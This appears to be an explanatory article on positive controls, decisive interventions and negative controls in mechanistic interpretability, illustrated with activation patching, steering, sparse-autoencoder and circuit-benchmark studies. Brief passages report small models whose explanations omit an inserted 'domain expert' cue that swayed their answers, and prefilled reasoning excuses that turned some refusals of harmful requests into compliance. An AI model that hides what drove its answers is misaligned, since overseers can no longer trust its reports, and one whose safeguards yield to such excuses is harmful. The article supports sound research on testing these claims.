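# Positive controls, decisive interventions and negative controls in mechanistic interpretability experiments

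## What an intervention experiment claims and why it needs controls

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a neural network arrives at its output. Researchers try to work out what the network's internal numbers represent and which of its parts turn one set of numbers into the next. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into three steps, which are breaking a network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing that hypothesis. The usual test is an intervention experiment, in which the researcher changes one part while the network runs and observes the effect on the output. Almost any large enough edit inside a network will change its output, so researchers add controls, which are extra runs that help separate the effect of the claimed mechanism from the edit's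 other effects.

### One claim and its vocabulary

An intervention experiment might test the claim that a particular direction in a language model's activation space encodes which city a landmark is in, and that the model uses this direction to complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".

Language models of this kind are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them layer by layer. The numbers it computes at a given point for a given input are called activations. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. The components that do this are attention heads, which move information between positions, and MLP layers, which consist of neurons and transform the vector at one position. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called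 a logit, for every possible next token. A circuit is a set of components and connections that a researcher claims carry out a behaviour together.

A direction is a vector in activation space that researchers take to represent a concept or variable. They turned to directions after finding that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. If h is the residual stream at one position and v is a direction of length 1, then h·v is a number that measures how much of h lies along v. If the claim about cities is right, this number should differ between landmarks in Rome and landmarks in Paris, and later layers should depend on the difference.

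The experimenter also needs a number for the output. A common choice is the gap between two answers' log-probabilities:

gap = log p(Rome) − log p(Paris)

With natural logarithms, a gap of 4 makes "Rome" about 55 times as probable as "Paris". The gap equals the difference between the two logits, because the term that turns logits into probabilities is the same for both answers and cancels. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this measure most when measures disagree. It responds to partial effects and is unaffected by any component that raises both cities equally, such as one that merely predicts that a place name comes next. However, an edit that damages the model indiscriminately pushes it towards random output, which closes the gap just as removing the city would. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two answers separately.

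### Ablation, patching and steering

Suppose the unedited gap is +4 for "The Colosseum is in" and −4 for "The Louvre is in". These figures and those in the three runs below are invented.

Ablation removes part of a model's activations. To ablate v, the experimenter runs the Colosseum prompt up to a chosen layer, subtracts the part of the residual stream that lies along v at the landmark's last token (h becomes h − (h·v)v), and lets the remaining layers run as usual. The gap falls from 4 to 1, so the model still prefers "Rome", but only by a factor of about 3. Experimenters can also ablate a whole attention head by overwriting its output with zero, an average or a value from another input, and the choice of replacement affects the result.

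Activation patching swaps something in. The experimenter runs the Louvre prompt and saves the activation at the same layer and the corresponding token. Then comes the Colosseum prompt, with the saved activation written over the original one, and the gap ends at −2. The two prompts were 8 units apart and the patch covered 6 of them, or 75 per cent. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer patching to ablation because the choice of prompts controls what changes. Both sentences are English and both state a location, so the patch leaves those facts alone, whereas an ablation may disturb any of them. A patch from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead look for where the model keeps track of the language. (Patches can also run from an intact prompt into a corrupted one or the other way round, and the two do not answer the same question.)

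In steering, the experimenter adds a multiple of v to the residual stream, so that h becomes h + αv. On the Louvre prompt, this raises the gap from −4 to +1, and the model now answers "Rome". But the experimenter chooses α, and adding a large enough multiple of an unrelated direction might also have moved the gap.

All three results are what we would expect if the claim about the city direction were true, but the intervention could also have produced them by disrupting the model's computation in general.

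### From present to used

Reports of such experiments often run together four statements of increasing strength:

- The variable is present. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on activations, can read the city from them.
- A component gets the credit. Some scoring method ranks one head, say, as responsible for much of the gap.
- An edit there changes the output.
- The model uses the variable. The output depends on which city the activation carries, over and above the fact that somebody disturbed the activation.

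*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) distinguishes four properties in the chain "present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used". There are examples of each difference.

An early example is a single neuron that tracked sentiment in a network trained to predict text. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) recounts that when Donnelly and Roegiest ablated this neuron in 2019, the network detected and labelled sentiment about as well as before. The neuron's tracking of sentiment therefore did not show that the network relied on it for these tasks.

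A component can also contribute a lot even though removing it has surprisingly little effect. Some networks contain backup heads that take over when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup replaced about 0.7 of the lost component's contribution. Suppose a head adds 2 units to the Rome–Paris gap, as measured directly from its output. With a backup of that strength, ablating the head would shrink the gap by only 0.6. A weak ablation result is therefore poor evidence that a component is idle.

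The last gap, between showing that an edit changes the output and showing that the model uses the variable, misleads most easily. Eftekharizadeh's own experiments are relevant to it. Small open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a sentence in which a "domain expert" endorsed a wrong option. In three of the four models, that sentence raised the rate of choosing the named option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When then asked to explain their answers, the models seldom mentioned the expert. This raises the question of whether the computation behind the explanation still used information about which option the expert had named.

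Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the answering run into the explaining run, and the output measure moved by 0.194. Activations from a run in which the expert had named a different option moved it by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect would have appeared whichever option the activations carried. In a version that kept token positions aligned, the difference between the two sources was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to +0.022. That interval does not rule out a real dependence on the option of about 2 per cent of the natural effect.

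The same experiments show that information can be easy to recover from a model's activations even when erasing it has no measurable effect on the output. In the model Qwen3-1.7B, directions fitted to the activations recovered the expert's option on held-out questions with an R² of 0.94, where 1 is perfect. Erasing the relevant direction moved the output 0.0000 times as far as changing the expert's sentence would have, with an interval from −0.0029 to +0.0030. Eftekharizadeh had chosen the layer where the option was easiest to recover. This was layer 3, where the activations are still close to the literal words of the prompt, so high readability there is weak evidence about how later computation uses the information. The null result covers only one edit, at one site and one strength. Eftekharizadeh takes it to mean only "not established", since the explanation could still depend on the expert's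 sentence by some other route.

### Three parts of a sound test

Getting from "an edit there changes the output" to "the model uses the variable" takes three kinds of evidence.

A positive control is a case where the effect is certainly present, so a test that misses it is faulty. Eftekharizadeh had one for the method of ranking components. On the answering run, where an inserted cue had a large effect, the top 24 of 476 components recovered 91 per cent of it, 2.85 times as much as matched random components, so the method could find a large effect. But when Eftekharizadeh rescored that result over the full sequence of tokens, the ratio dropped to 1.28, and one random component reproduced 104 per cent of the effect. A positive control shows that a method works only for the measure used and for effects of roughly that size.

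An intervention is decisive when the rival explanations predict different outcomes. The ablation in the cities example was not decisive, because the gap should shrink whether v carries the city or the edit merely disturbs the model. A better test is to patch the Colosseum run twice, once from "The Louvre is in" and once from "The Trevi Fountain is in". If the activation carries the city, the Louvre patch should push the gap below zero and the Trevi patch should leave it near +4. If an activation from any other run merely disturbs the model, both patches should lower the gap by similar amounts.

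A negative control matches the real test but lacks the claimed mechanism. Suppose that removing a random direction, with an edit of the same size, lowers the gap from 4 to 3. Of the 3 units that the city direction seemed to account for, 1 comes free with any edit of that kind. Eftekharizadeh writes the remainder as

specificity = Δ(I_C) − Δ(I_0)

where Δ is the change in the output, I_C the edit aimed at the variable and I_0 the matched edit without it. Here the specificity is 3 − 1 = 2. A single random direction may be a lucky or unlucky draw, so experimenters repeat the control many times and compare the real effect with the whole spread, the null distribution.

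| | What the experimenter does | Expected result | What a pass rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive control | Applies the same method and measure to a case where the effect certainly exists | A clear effect of about the known size | A test too blunt to detect effects of that size | Whether the test can detect smaller effects, and whether the claim holds in the real case |
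| Decisive intervention | Makes an edit on which the claim and a named rival disagree | The outcome that only the claim predicts | The named rival | Rivals that nobody has named, and other prompts or models |
| Negative control | Repeats the test without the claimed variable, matching the rest as closely as possible | No effect, or much less than in the real test | General disturbance, or whatever else the control shares with the real test, as the source of the whole effect | Differences that the matching missed, such as the size of the edit |

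Eftekharizadeh's experiments show why the entries in the last column matter. One of the four models, Llama-3.2-1B, passed the negative controls on one type of edit, but an audit then found that the real edits had been roughly three to twelve times as large as the control edits. The design also had no decisive intervention for one rival explanation. Changing the option that the expert named also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer under discussion, so even a clean pass could not have separated the effect of the named option from the effect of agreement.

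### Where the terms come from

Scientists used positive and negative controls before they had names for them. In 1872 the botanist Ferdinand Cohn, studying how much heat bacteria survive, kept two unboiled tubes of the same bacterial fluid beside the heated ones. Bacteria always grew in both, so if a heated tube stayed clear, the cause was not a fluid in which bacteria couldn't grow. A modern screen for drugs against biofilm, the protective layer around bacterial colonies, has both controls on one plate. Some wells contain an antibiotic that blocks all growth of the film, and others contain no compound, so the film should grow freely. Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2025) use this example in *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*, and they complain that basic science has never defined the two terms precisely. Their scheme separates a treatment that should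 have no effect from an outcome that the real treatment should not affect. In interpretability, the counterparts are a random direction and an unrelated task that the edit should not disrupt. The random direction is a slightly imperfect fit because a random edit usually does something. It is closer to a placebo, which Hunter and colleagues keep apart from true null treatments for the same reason. Researchers therefore compare the real edit's effect with the control's effect, not with zero.

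Epidemiologists adopted negative controls from laboratory science. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, credit Lipsitch and colleagues with popularising the term in epidemiology and trace the reasoning back to specificity, one of Bradford Hill's criteria for judging whether an association is causal. *Causal inference with observational data* gives the example of smoking, which is associated with suicide and could plausibly cause it, but is associated just as strongly with homicide, where a causal link is not plausible. Something other than smoking probably produces at least part of both associations. According to Bots and colleagues, a valid negative control of this type must have no causal link to the exposure or outcome under study, and it must share the same sources of bias. Interpretability experiments tend to break the second condition. For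 example, a random direction that receives a much smaller edit than the real one meets the first condition but not the second.

"Decisive intervention" is a description rather than an established term. It is closest to the crucial experiment, an idea that goes back to Francis Bacon. To find out whether weight is inherent in bodies or comes from the earth's attraction, Bacon proposed carrying a clock driven by weights and a clock driven by a spring up a tall steeple. The weight-driven clock should fall behind only if weight comes from the earth's attraction. Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, turned this approach into a repeatable procedure: listing alternative hypotheses, devising an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, running it cleanly, and starting again with the hypotheses that remain. The standard objection, associated with the philosopher Pierre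 Duhem, is that a prediction may fail because of the apparatus or some background assumption. A positive control answers part of this objection by showing that the apparatus works.

Leavitt and Morcos applied this way of thinking to interpretability in 2020, arguing that the field relied too heavily on intuition and attractive pictures. They start with a weak hypothesis, that neurons selective for a feature are "the foundation" of a network's function, and strengthen it in stages. No result could count against the original version. A better version predicts that such neurons exist, which is testable but doesn't address what they do. An even better one predicts that ablating them will lower accuracy. The strongest version compares two accounts that predict different results. If the network relies on single neurons, ablating a neuron selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects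 in proportion to its selectivity. If it relies more on patterns spread across neurons, removing a direction that represents curves should lower accuracy more than removing any single neuron does.

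## Positive controls that show the test can detect a real effect

Suppose a researcher runs the ablation that Leavitt and Morcos proposed, removing a neuron selective for curves, and accuracy on round objects stays the same. The network may not rely on that neuron, but the same result could also occur because the code edited the wrong layer, accuracy was already at chance, or the test used too few images to reveal a drop of 2 percentage points. The researcher needs a positive control to tell these explanations apart.

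### What a null result is worth

The sensitivity of a test is the probability that it finds an effect when there is one. Large effects are easier to find than small ones, so statisticians usually state this probability for an effect of a particular size and call it the test's power. If α is the probability of a false alarm, a null result favours "no effect" over "an effect of that size" by a factor of

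(1 − α) / (1 − power)

With α = 0.05 and a power of 0.9, the factor is 9.5, which is fairly strong evidence that the effect is absent. If the power is 0.1 instead, the factor is 1.06, which is almost no evidence.

A positive control can show that a test's negative results are not evidence of absence. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tests whether certain directions in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, lie inside a three-dimensional subspace of moral directions. One of these directions separates refusing a request from complying with it. Each direction's score was the share of its length that falls inside the subspace. As a positive control, Reblitz-Richardson held out known moral directions one at a time and projected each onto the subspace, which gave scores of 0.40 to 0.47. The 95th percentile for random directions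 with the same covariance as the activations was 0.557. A known moral direction could therefore score lower than a random one, so a low score for the refusal direction was not evidence that it lay outside the subspace.

The cause was the choice of token. At the last token before the model's reply, the activations vary in only about 15 effective dimensions, and a random direction in 15 dimensions typically has about √(3/15) ≈ 0.45 of its length inside any three of them.

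### Sources of a known effect

A full patch, which replaces the whole activation, is the most direct reference for measuring the effect of a partial patch. If the full patch moves the output, the test can detect information at that site. Reblitz-Richardson swapped activations between 23 matched pairs of requests in OLMo-3. The full patch moved the refusal measure by −0.0833, a patch confined to the moral subspace moved it by −0.0282, and a patch of three random dimensions moved it by −0.0005. The moral subspace thus carried about 34 per cent of the full effect on refusal, and it carried 52 per cent of the full effect on the model's moral judgement. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) similarly uses a patch through all the remaining layers as the reference for smaller edits.

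A gradient can be used to construct an edit with a known effect, without a second prompt. Let m be the output measure, such as the Rome–Paris gap, and g its gradient with respect to the activation. A small step of length ε along g raises m by about ε‖g‖, and no other direction raises it faster. If a test misses this edit, it will probably miss other small edits of the same length. Detecting the edit is less informative, because a direction the model uses may have a much weaker effect per unit of length.

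Researchers can also choose an input that strongly affects the model's answers. Eftekharizadeh tried several kinds of misleading cue and kept the "domain expert" sentence because it flipped the most answers. A later null result is therefore hard to blame on a weak cue. However, this shows only that the sentence changes the answer. An edit to one layer could still give a null result because it is too small or in the wrong place.

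When an edit has little effect on one output, researchers can also test it on another output that it should change. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes an attempt to change the wagers of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, by steering it along a direction that separates realised outcomes from those still on paper. The direction might affect wagers only weakly and still affect something else, so the researchers also asked the model to classify each of 648 scenarios as REALIZED or PAPER, and compared the log-probabilities of the two labels under steering. This control differed from the wager experiment in its steering strengths and in using a direction fitted to all the example pairs, rather than only the training pairs.

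Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, varies the direction instead, using the model's own decision direction as the positive control for steering along others. (Checking a whole method, as opposed to one experiment, calls for networks whose mechanism is known.)

### Enriched features in a sparse autoencoder

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports an experiment in which a positive control changed the interpretation of a result that already had negative controls. The experiment studied sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which represent a model's activations using a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers commonly name a feature after the concept that appears unusually often where the feature is active. The experiment measured how often such a feature also contributes to the model's predictions of that concept.

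The researchers trained SAEs in four settings, using two layers from each of two open models, Pythia-160M (160 million parameters, layers 4 and 8) and Pythia-410M (410 million parameters, layers 8 and 16). Both models are far smaller than current commercial ones. Each SAE had 6,144 or 8,192 features, with 32 active at a time. The researchers used 60 per cent of 1,200 text sequences to train the SAEs, 20 per cent to name the features and 20 per cent to test the names, so they tested each name on sequences they had not used to choose it.

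A "concept" here was simply the next token. The enrichment of a feature for a token C is

enrichment = P(next token is C | feature fires) / P(next token is C)

and a feature passed if its enrichment for its top token exceeded 4. The researchers first checked this threshold on four empty candidates in each setting: a random direction, a real feature's direction with its coordinates shuffled, the same direction with noise added, and a feature that almost never fired. All 16 failed. None scored above 1.2, whereas the real features behind the noisy copies scored between 137 and 187. The threshold therefore stops very poor imitations, but the 16 rejections say little about how it would treat better ones.

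Next came the ablation. The researchers took the 150 most enriched features in each setting and, for each one, subtracted its contribution from the residual stream. They then measured the increase in the prediction loss, which is the negative log-probability of the correct next token. If ΔL_C is the increase at positions where C comes next and ΔL_¬C the increase everywhere else, the score of feature f is

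S_f = (ΔL_C − ΔL_¬C) / SE[ΔL_C − ΔL_¬C]

where SE is the standard error, calculated from the differences within each sequence. A feature counted as supported if S_f exceeded 1.96 and ΔL_C was positive. In other words, removing the feature had to harm predictions of its own concept, and harm them clearly more than other predictions.

Of the 600 features, 191 could not be tested because the token was too rare in the test sequences, and another 4 had no suitable matched control. Of the 191, 118 shared one token, the "send" in "Townsend", which came from a single article. Ablation supported 183 of the remaining 405 features, or 45%. Counting the untestable features as failures would lower this to 31%.

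The researchers matched each selected feature with three control features from the same layer that had similar firing rates and strengths but different top tokens. When they ablated the controls and scored them on the selected feature's concept, the rate of support was 0.005. Enrichment is therefore a guide to what a feature does, well beyond what its general level of activity would explain.

### Three acceptance rates

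*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* summarises experiments of this form with three rates. G(c) equals 1 if candidate c passes the descriptive test (here, enrichment), and H(c) equals 1 if c passes an independent test of what the claim implies (here, ablation). V is a set of candidates known to be empty, and P is a set known to be genuine.

- Null acceptance rate: NAR = (1/|V|) Σ G(c), summed over V. This is the share of empty candidates that the descriptive test accepts.
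- Positive acceptance rate: PAR = (1/|P|) Σ G(c), summed over P. This is the share of genuine candidates that it accepts.
- Consequence agreement rate: CAR = P(H(c) = 1 | G(c) = 1, c not in V). This is the share of accepted candidates, leaving out the known empty ones, that the independent test supports.

Enrichment had a NAR of 0 out of 16. A test that rejects everything would have the same NAR, so the PAR is also needed. In a separate experiment on protein language models, the researchers tested proposed mappings between the activations of two models. Their known positives were a mapping from a layer to itself, which could fail only if the code was broken, and a more realistic mapping between adjacent layers of one model. The procedure accepted both in all three configurations, for a PAR of 1.00.

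The CAR depends on the independent test as much as on the candidates. Let π be the share of accepted features that really have a concept-specific effect, s the sensitivity of the ablation test and f its false-positive rate. Then

CAR = πs + (1 − π)f

The matched controls suggest that f is close to zero, so π ≈ CAR/s. A CAR of 0.45 could mean that 45 per cent of the features have the effect and the test finds them all, or that 90 per cent have it and the test finds half of them.

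### What the ablation result means in each setting

To estimate the sensitivity, s, the researchers computed the gradient of each concept token's logit with respect to the residual stream and ablated that direction instead of the feature. They expected this to harm predictions of the concept more than other predictions. The last column below is the share of supported features divided by the detection rate for the gradient directions. If that rate is a good estimate of s, the result approximates π.

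| Setting | Enriched features supported | Gradient directions detected | Gradient ablations with the wrong sign | Supported ÷ detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 1.05 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 6.0 |

At layer 8 of Pythia-160M, the test detected every gradient direction, so the 46 per cent of features it did not support must have either no concept-specific effect under ablation or a weaker one than the gradient directions had. Layer 4 had the lowest support. Missed effects explain only a little of this, since correcting for them raises the estimate from 0.24 to 0.30. Across the two settings together, the test detected 0.90 of the gradient directions and supported 0.40 of the features and 0.000 of the matched controls.

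In the two Pythia-410M settings, the last column exceeds 1, which is impossible for a proportion. The test detected features more often than it detected the supposedly easy cases, so the detection rate in these settings cannot be its sensitivity to features. The control itself had failed, and 93 per cent of the gradient ablations at layer 8 had the wrong sign, meaning they harmed predictions of the concept less than predictions elsewhere.

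One possible explanation is that ablating a direction has a different effect from adding it. Ablation removes the activation h's component along the gradient g, which changes the logit by approximately −h·g. If h·g is negative, this raises the logit and helps the model predict the concept. A small step against the gradient would have predictably lowered the logit, but it would have been a different edit from the one applied to the features.

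The supported features in Pythia-410M still count as evidence of a concept-specific effect, because the matched controls almost never passed (0.00 at layer 16 and 0.02 at layer 8). But it is unclear whether the remaining 42 and 58 per cent lack the effect or the test missed it. The pooled 0.45 is therefore best read as a rough lower bound on the share of testable, highly enriched features that have a concept-specific effect.

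Even 0.90 is probably too high. The researchers fitted the gradients on the same sequences they used to test them. They also used the sign of the score that determines detection to decide which settings had a valid control, and settings with few wrong signs will tend to have high detection rates. Another experiment activated features where they were normally inactive. It supported 0.65 of the 405 features, including 100 of the 222 that had failed under ablation. It had no matched controls, so general disturbance may explain some of those 100 results. About 0.30 of the features had support from neither intervention.

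### Whether the edit ran and the measure could respond

A positive control may show only that the edit took place. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), removing a random direction at every layer left the behaviour under study intact but changed the wording of 42 out of 50 completions, so the edit had reached the output. Eftekharizadeh calls this a liveness check and keeps it separate from power. An edit that can change the text may still be too weak to change the behaviour, and raising its strength until something happens would amount to searching for a positive result.

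The measure must also be able to change when the intervention has an effect. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) points out that accuracy already at its floor cannot show further damage, and uses log-probabilities instead. Comparing generated text can also miss real effects. If the model always picks the most probable token, an edit can shift every probability without ever changing which token ranks first. The text then stays the same, and the measured effect is zero.

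In Reblitz-Richardson's experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, a patch that swapped the content of requests changed the refusal measure erratically, with a standard deviation of 0.31 around a median of 0.03. The same patch moved the model's moral judgement consistently. This second result was a positive control, and it showed that the patch worked and the problem was with the refusal measure. The model already refused 83 to 100 per cent of the requests, so its refusals had almost no room to increase (a ceiling effect). The control could not show whether the patched content affects refusal. Testing that would require requests that the model refuses only some of the time.

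### Power at the size the claim implies

A control with a huge effect can confirm that the edit and the measure both work, but it gives little evidence that the test can detect smaller effects. In the invented cities experiment, a full patch moved the Rome–Paris gap by 6 units. If the effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the average over 100 prompts is 2/√100 = 0.2. The full patch's effect is then 30 standard errors from zero, so the test will practically never miss it.

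Suppose the claim is that one attention head carries 5 per cent of this effect, or 0.3 units, which is 1.5 standard errors. With the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, the test would detect an effect of this size only about 32 per cent of the time. By the formula given earlier, a null result would favour "no effect" by a factor of only 0.95/0.68 = 1.4.

The smallest effect that a test finds 80 per cent of the time is its minimum detectable effect. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of language models that grade other models' output, calculates it as

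MDE = 2.8 × standard error

where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance threshold, and 0.84, for the 80 per cent power. With 100 prompts the MDE in the cities example is 0.56 units. Bringing it down to 0.3 would take about 350 prompts.

When a result is null, the minimum detectable effect (MDE) indicates how large an effect the test could have missed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* estimated one effect at −0.088 standard deviations with an MDE of 0.144, so its design would more often than not have missed a true effect as large as the estimate. In Reblitz-Richardson's patching experiment, the MDE for refusal was 0.0238, so the test could not reliably have detected a patch that produced a quarter of the full effect (0.021).

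The minimum detectable effect (MDE) calculation should use the number of independent units, which may be smaller than the number of measurements. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports an MDE of 0.335 standard deviations for a design with 195 measurements, but notes that these came from only 75 prompts. If measurements from the same prompt were fully redundant, the MDE would be about 0.54 standard deviations.

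Finding no effect in a very small sample rules out little. Reblitz-Richardson began the reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, with text excusing a harmful request, and none of 7 refusals turned into compliance. When an event occurs 0 times in n trials, a common rule of thumb puts the 95 per cent upper bound on its rate at 3/n, which here is 43 per cent. In a later series with excuses ranging from weak to strong, the strong ones turned 6 of 10 refusals into compliance.

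A positive control of adjustable size tests power directly. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, steered Qwen3-14B along a direction meant to make it less sycophantic and asked whether this moved its answers further than comparison directions that disturbed the model equally on neutral prompts. The full audit came out negative. A direction for continuing English text in French passed an audit of the same design, both in this model and in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, so the audit was possible to pass. But French is a large and obvious change. Luo and colleagues therefore also built directions with a chosen alignment t to the gradient of the behaviour score:

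v(t) = ‖v‖ (t ĝ + √(1 − t²) n̂)

Here ‖v‖ is the length of the real steering direction, ĝ is the gradient scaled to length 1, and n̂ is a unit vector perpendicular to ĝ. The audit's test of the average effect detected these directions at t = 0.20 but not at 0.15 or below. The real direction had an alignment of 0.154, at the edge of what the test could detect.

That limit depended on the comparison directions. One of the three families kept much of the real direction, so it was unusually hard to beat. When the test used only random directions, an alignment of somewhere between 0.05 and 0.07 was enough, and the real direction passed easily. The full audit also required an effect on the items that responded least, and the graded directions did not measure the power of that part of the audit. Luo and colleagues therefore treat the negative verdict as a failure to establish the claim, not as evidence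 that the effect is absent.

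## Testing a method on networks whose mechanism is known

The graded directions in *SteerCheck* measured how small an effect one audit could detect in one model. A method that proposes mechanisms, such as a circuit search algorithm or an SAE, needs a broader check because its output is a claim about which parts of a network do what. Checking that claim requires knowing the true mechanism, which nobody knows for an ordinary language model. Researchers therefore build networks around a mechanism they chose and measure how much of it the method recovers. They have written the weights directly, trained networks to follow a given circuit, generated artificial activations from known features, and fine-tuned language models to behave unusually.

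### Weights compiled from a program

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) wrote *Tracr*, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position independently, as an MLP layer does. A select-aggregate operation picks positions by a rule and averages a value over them, as an attention head does. The compiler lays out the program's steps as a graph, lists the values each step can take, translates each step into an MLP or attention block, assigns the blocks to layers and fills in the weight matrices. It gives each variable a separate part of the residual stream.

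One of their programs computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Its compiled network has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the input, one marks whether the current token is "x", and one holds the answer. An MLP layer writes the marker, and the next attention layer averages it over the current and earlier positions. The first attention layer and the last MLP layer do nothing and are there only because the architecture alternates attention and MLP layers.

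For the input "x a c x", the marker is 1, 0, 0, 1 and the final answer is 2/4. Patching the marker at "a" from 0 to 1 must raise the final answer to 3/4, and patching the idle layers from another input must leave it at 2/4. A method that finds no effect in the first case, or an effect in the second, is wrong.

Compiled networks provide this precision but are less realistic than trained ones. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most weights and activations in compiled networks are zero. These networks also have no superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that their attention is always hard, or all-or-nothing, and that they often have more layers than they need. A search that just selected the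 parts with nonzero weights might do well on a compiled network and be useless on a trained one.

Lindner and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by compressing the residual stream with a learned projection, which forces variables to share dimensions. However, components that were entirely zero stayed zero.

### Networks trained to follow a circuit

Gupta and colleagues kept the compiled circuits but trained new networks to carry them out. They assigned each circuit component to a component of a new transformer, then used activation patching to train the transformer. They ran both the circuit and the transformer on a base input b, replaced the activations of one circuit component and its assigned transformer component with each component's own value on a source input s, and penalised any difference between the two outputs.

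An earlier version of this procedure never patched the unassigned components, and these often ended up affecting the output. Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for that:

strictness loss = Σ Loss(y_b, output on b with an unassigned component set to its value on s)

where y_b is the correct output for b and the sum runs over pairs of inputs. For the 16 networks in their main evaluation, they trained until two things held on every validation example. Patching an assigned component gave the output that the circuit predicted, and patching an unassigned one left the output unchanged. The full collection has 86 networks. All but one follow compiled programs, and the last follows a simplified circuit for indirect object identification, the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

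The correct circuit is less certain here than in a compiled network. Replacing unassigned components with their averages also had no effect, but replacing them with zeros did. Gupta and colleagues accept that this may mean the circuits are "not entirely true", though they note that many researchers distrust zero ablation. They do know that the network behaves like the circuit under patches from other inputs to the same task. Many circuit-search methods use the same kind of patch, which may give those methods an advantage.

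They scored each method by having it rank the network's edges (the connections between components) and calculating the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge from outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The five methods they compared included ACDC, which uses patches to test which edges it can remove, and subnetwork probing, which uses gradients to learn which components to keep. They also included edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each patch from a single gradient, and a variant with integrated gradients, which averages several gradients taken between the two inputs.

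Earlier comparisons on a few tasks, some using Tracr networks, had found ACDC and subnetwork probing about equally good. On the 16 trained networks, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004), and a randomly chosen ACDC score beat a randomly chosen subnetwork-probing score about 74 per cent of the time. Plain attribution patching did poorly. Gupta and colleagues found no significant difference between ACDC and the integrated-gradients variant and concluded that they were equally good, but a null result from only 16 networks is weak support for that. They also noticed that the gradients were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfect scores. Such small gradients would handicap gradient methods, but ordinary models may not have them.

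After finding a circuit, researchers still have to explain what its parts do. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) labelled 163 components in 84 of these networks with one of five roles and a short description. They gave AI agents each circuit and asked what its components did. Agents built on four language models, all since superseded, chose the right role for 67 to 79 per cent of components. Always choosing the most common role would have scored 44 per cent. The agents' written descriptions were weaker, and the best agent averaged 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. Khan and colleagues left out the networks for indirect object identification because an agent might remember the published answer instead of working it out. Using custom-built circuits reduces that risk.

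### Known circuits beside ordinary models

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, tested search methods on a network of this kind and on four ordinary open models with 117 million to 8 billion parameters. They trained the first network on indirect object identification with a known circuit, so they could score it by AUROC. For the ordinary models, they measured how well the proposed circuit reproduced the full model's behaviour, a property called faithfulness:

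f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the gap between the logits of two answers, C is the circuit running alone, N is the full network, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. Suppose in the cities example the full network has a gap of +4, the fully ablated network −4, and the circuit +2. Then f = 6/8 = 0.75. Mueller and colleagues calculated f for circuits of many sizes and measured the area between the curve and the line f = 1. They call this area the circuit-model distance (CMD), and the best score is 0.

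| Method, on indirect object identification | Known circuit (AUROC, higher is better) | GPT-2 Small (CMD, lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B (CMD, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching, one edge at a time | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| With integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| With integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
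| Learned mask over edges | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Attribution patching with integrated gradients over inputs had the best average score across all tasks and models, though some other methods came close. Small differences on a single known circuit mean little, since even random ranking, which should score 0.5, was off by 0.06.

For two methods, the results on the known circuit conflict with those on ordinary models. Information flow routes, which looks for similar vectors at the two ends of an edge without intervening, did as well as integrated gradients over inputs on the known circuit but hardly better than chance on Qwen-2.5. Exact patching had the best score on GPT-2 but was worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, or that the effects of single edges poorly predict what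 happens when many edges are removed at once. Neither suggestion readily explains a ranking worse than random. The two tests also measure different things, because a circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour without being the one the model uses.

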